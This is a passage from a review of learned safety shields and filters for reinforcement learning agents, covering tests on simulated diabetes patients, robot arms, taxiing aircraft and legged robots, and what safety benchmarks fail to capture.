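| Type 1 diabetes | +4.5 | −0.2 to +8.1 | 0 |
| Type 2 with an insulin pump | +7.8 | +2.0 to +14.2 | 2 |
| Type 2 without a pump | +4.4 | +0.7 to +11.8 | 3 |

Averaged over the three groups, CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO reached about 87% with the shield, close to the 87% and 85% they reached without it on the training patients. A benchmark whose dynamics stay the same after training would not show this benefit, so it can make shields look worse as well as better. The adaptive shield that Kwon and colleagues tested on robots with changing physics had a less consistent effect, so the diabetes result may not carry over to other tasks.

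The shield did little for PCPO because it can only choose among the actions that the policy proposes. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that the level fell too low, then recommended food, which started the cycle again. All of the patients were simulated, and Kwon, Lamp and Feng say that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the learned model's forecasts.

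To test their filter on a real robot arm under new conditions, Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to cause a spill. The filter still prevented spills when they used Skittles bags of other colours or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold different sweets. The researchers suspect that the image network recognized the M&M's bags as similar objects, but the part of the model that predicts movement had learned only how a Skittles bag behaves.

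Gaps in the training data can also make a shield too cautious. In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data with no right turns. The resulting shield classified a state as unsafe if turning right was the only way to avoid an obstacle.

### Errors in perception

Many benchmarks give the agent exact measurements, and those with images render them cleanly. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the system classifies a wall as open road, the shield checks the agent's actions against the wrong situation.

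*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies imperfect perception with a simulated aeroplane on a taxiway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The paper's version of the network gives a set of possible positions instead of one estimate, and the set is meant to contain the true position with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every position in the set.

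The plane generally crashed more often when the shield used only the network's single best guess of the plane's position. When the shield instead used a set of possible positions with a 95% probability of including the true one, the plane also completed more missions. At 99% and above, the sets became so large that the shield often permitted no action. A test that counts only crashes would rank these stricter settings as better, although the plane often can't finish its mission.

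The network's error rates also have to come from data. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) give each error rate a range, as robust shields do for transition probabilities, and track every belief about the true state that fits the ranges. In their worked example, the system is in state 1 with 40% to 60% probability. An observation more typical of state 1 raises this to between 54% and 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1 and has to be safe with 60% probability, the shield still blocks it, because the probability could be as low as 54%.

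In tests on four simulated tasks, shields based on point estimates of the network's error rates were too optimistic. An older method that ignores the probabilities and considers only which observations are possible was often too restrictive to use. The proposed method, which uses ranges of error rates, was too slow for the largest models. The ranges also can't fully protect against changes after deployment, such as a dirty lens that makes the network fail more often than it did in the data.

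Noise and delay affect even filters that don't use a learned model of the dynamics. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) compared six filters on a simulated humanoid robot and found that crowded obstacles, sensor noise and delayed measurements could change how safe and effective they were. A filter may also worsen its own perception, as in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), where the safe actions sometimes moved a robot arm out of the camera's view, which made the filter less effective.

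### Short horizons and single rules

Some dangers develop slowly. Nakamura and colleagues simulated an arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recording, the red blocks fell at step 28, but the learned filter classified the fall as unavoidable at step 14. A shield that looked only five steps ahead would have predicted the fall too late for the arm to prevent it. Insulin also acts with a delay, and several doses that each look harmless can add up to a dangerous one.

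Short tests also miss risk that builds up over time. In the four-step example, a 10% risk at every step added up to 34%. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues proved that 34% is the most that four such steps can add up to in any environment, provided that perception is perfect and the shield always leaves at least one action. Looking further ahead may help in a particular environment, but it doesn't lower this general limit.

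Most benchmarks also simplify safety to a single rule. The task with the red blocks is a better approximation of household safety, because the arm may touch, push and tilt the blocks as long as they stay upright, which a distance limit can't express. A policy trained with a penalty knocked over at least one block in 36% of 50 attempts, compared with 20% when the filter was on, but that difference could be due to chance.

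A shield can also enforce its own rule while the robot breaks another. In the study of language-conditioned filters, the robot had to stack blocks in a given order. The filter was good at enforcing the order, which was the benchmark's rule, but it wasn't designed to prevent collisions. The arm increasingly hit the blocks it had already stacked, and the robot often failed to build the tower.

### Shields on real robots

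Könighofer and colleagues describe the use of shields in robotics and driving as the first steps towards real-world applications. The few tests with measured failures are small.

The robot arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs with the careless policy alone, and in 4 of 15 with the learned filter added. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from 8% to 55%. The filter also made the spills smaller. Three of the four were a single sweet, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled most of the bag. With a good policy, one sweet fell out across 15 runs whether the filter was on or off, so the filter did not interfere with it.

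*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a test with a wheeled delivery robot. Its safety filter learned to estimate danger from simulated warehouses and then ran on the robot without further training. The robot completed all ten obstacle courses with the filter and seven with the best unfiltered planner. That gap could easily be due to chance, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The filter's safety estimate occasionally dropped slightly below the safe limit, possibly because the model didn't quite match the robot, but a safety margin around the obstacles prevented collisions.

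*Layered Safety* (2026) tested whether a four-legged robot could dodge up to three balls rolled at it. Failures became more frequent as the task got harder. One of the filters failed partly because its simple model ignored the limits of the robot's motors. This model was written by hand, but a learned model could have the same flaw if its data never included the motors at their limit.

*FAITH* was also demonstrated on a humanoid, but without safety statistics or measurements of how sensor noise and delays affected the filter. None of these tests included worn joints or broken motors. *Failing Gracefully* points out that robots often can't detect such faults in time, and that most filters are designed to prevent failures rather than limit the damage afterwards.

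### Why designers keep the tasks simple

Benchmark designers have criticized one another's tasks for years. *HASARD* (2025) describes many safety benchmarks as simplistic two-dimensional problems and offers tasks in a first-person video game instead. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) similarly criticizes suites that simulate some difficulties of real tasks without addressing the real problems directly. But *HASARD* isn't meant to reproduce the full complexity of the real world either.

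Benchmarks leave these things out for good reasons. Researchers have to train agents many times to tune them, repeat the results and find out which part of a method matters. *CRAX* trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks on ordinary processors, so Tomilin and colleagues could run each method with ten seeds for 500 million steps. At 15 steps per second, one such run on a physical robot would take more than a year. Oh and colleagues value Safety-Gymnasium because its common tasks and measures make new methods easy to compare.

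The simple tasks are also far from solved. None of the seven safe learning methods in *CRAX* was best on every task, and they mostly failed to learn safe behaviour from images. If an agent fails with perfect labels and fixed dynamics, adding noise won't reveal much more about it.

The other reason is ethical. It would be wrong to let a robot hit people thousands of times to find out which shield learns fastest. Kwon, Lamp and Feng note that doctors can't let an agent learn by trial and error on patients.

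These arguments justify using simple benchmarks to compare methods, but not to predict how safe a shield will be after deployment. Kwon, Lamp and Feng themselves warn that researchers could end up optimizing for the simulator's measures and that users could rely too heavily on shields whose models fail under unexpected conditions.

### What a better benchmark could add

Benchmark designers could close many of the gaps without giving up speed or repeatability. To close the others, they need measurements from the places where the system will operate.

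| Gap | What a benchmark could add | What only field data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Missing, late and wrong labels | How often real supervisors make mistakes, and in which situations |
| Harm | Severity scores, damage that lasts for the rest of the run, and a cap on training violations | What a failure actually costs |
| Rare events | Many simulations of each known trigger | How often the triggers occur, and which ones nobody thought of |
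| Dynamics | Robots, loads and surfaces that appear only in the test | Which changes happen in use, including wear and broken parts |
| Perception | Noise, delays and blocked cameras | The errors of a particular sensor in real light and weather |
| Rules | Several rules at once | Which rules the designers forgot |

A cap on training violations would change the benchmarks most. For example, training might end after an agent's tenth violation, and the researchers would then test what it had learned. Under that rule, most of the learned shields described here would have had to stop training long before their models were reliable, unless they began with recorded data or a model from a simulator.

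Engineers can collect field data without causing accidents. The shield that Scarbro and Mangal designed needs sensor readings paired with the true state, which engineers can record while a person drives the vehicle safely. They can also run a shield without giving it control and log when it would have intervened. Such a log would show how often the shield would block harmless actions, but it would contain few examples of dangerous actions the shield would fail to block, because a careful driver rarely takes them.
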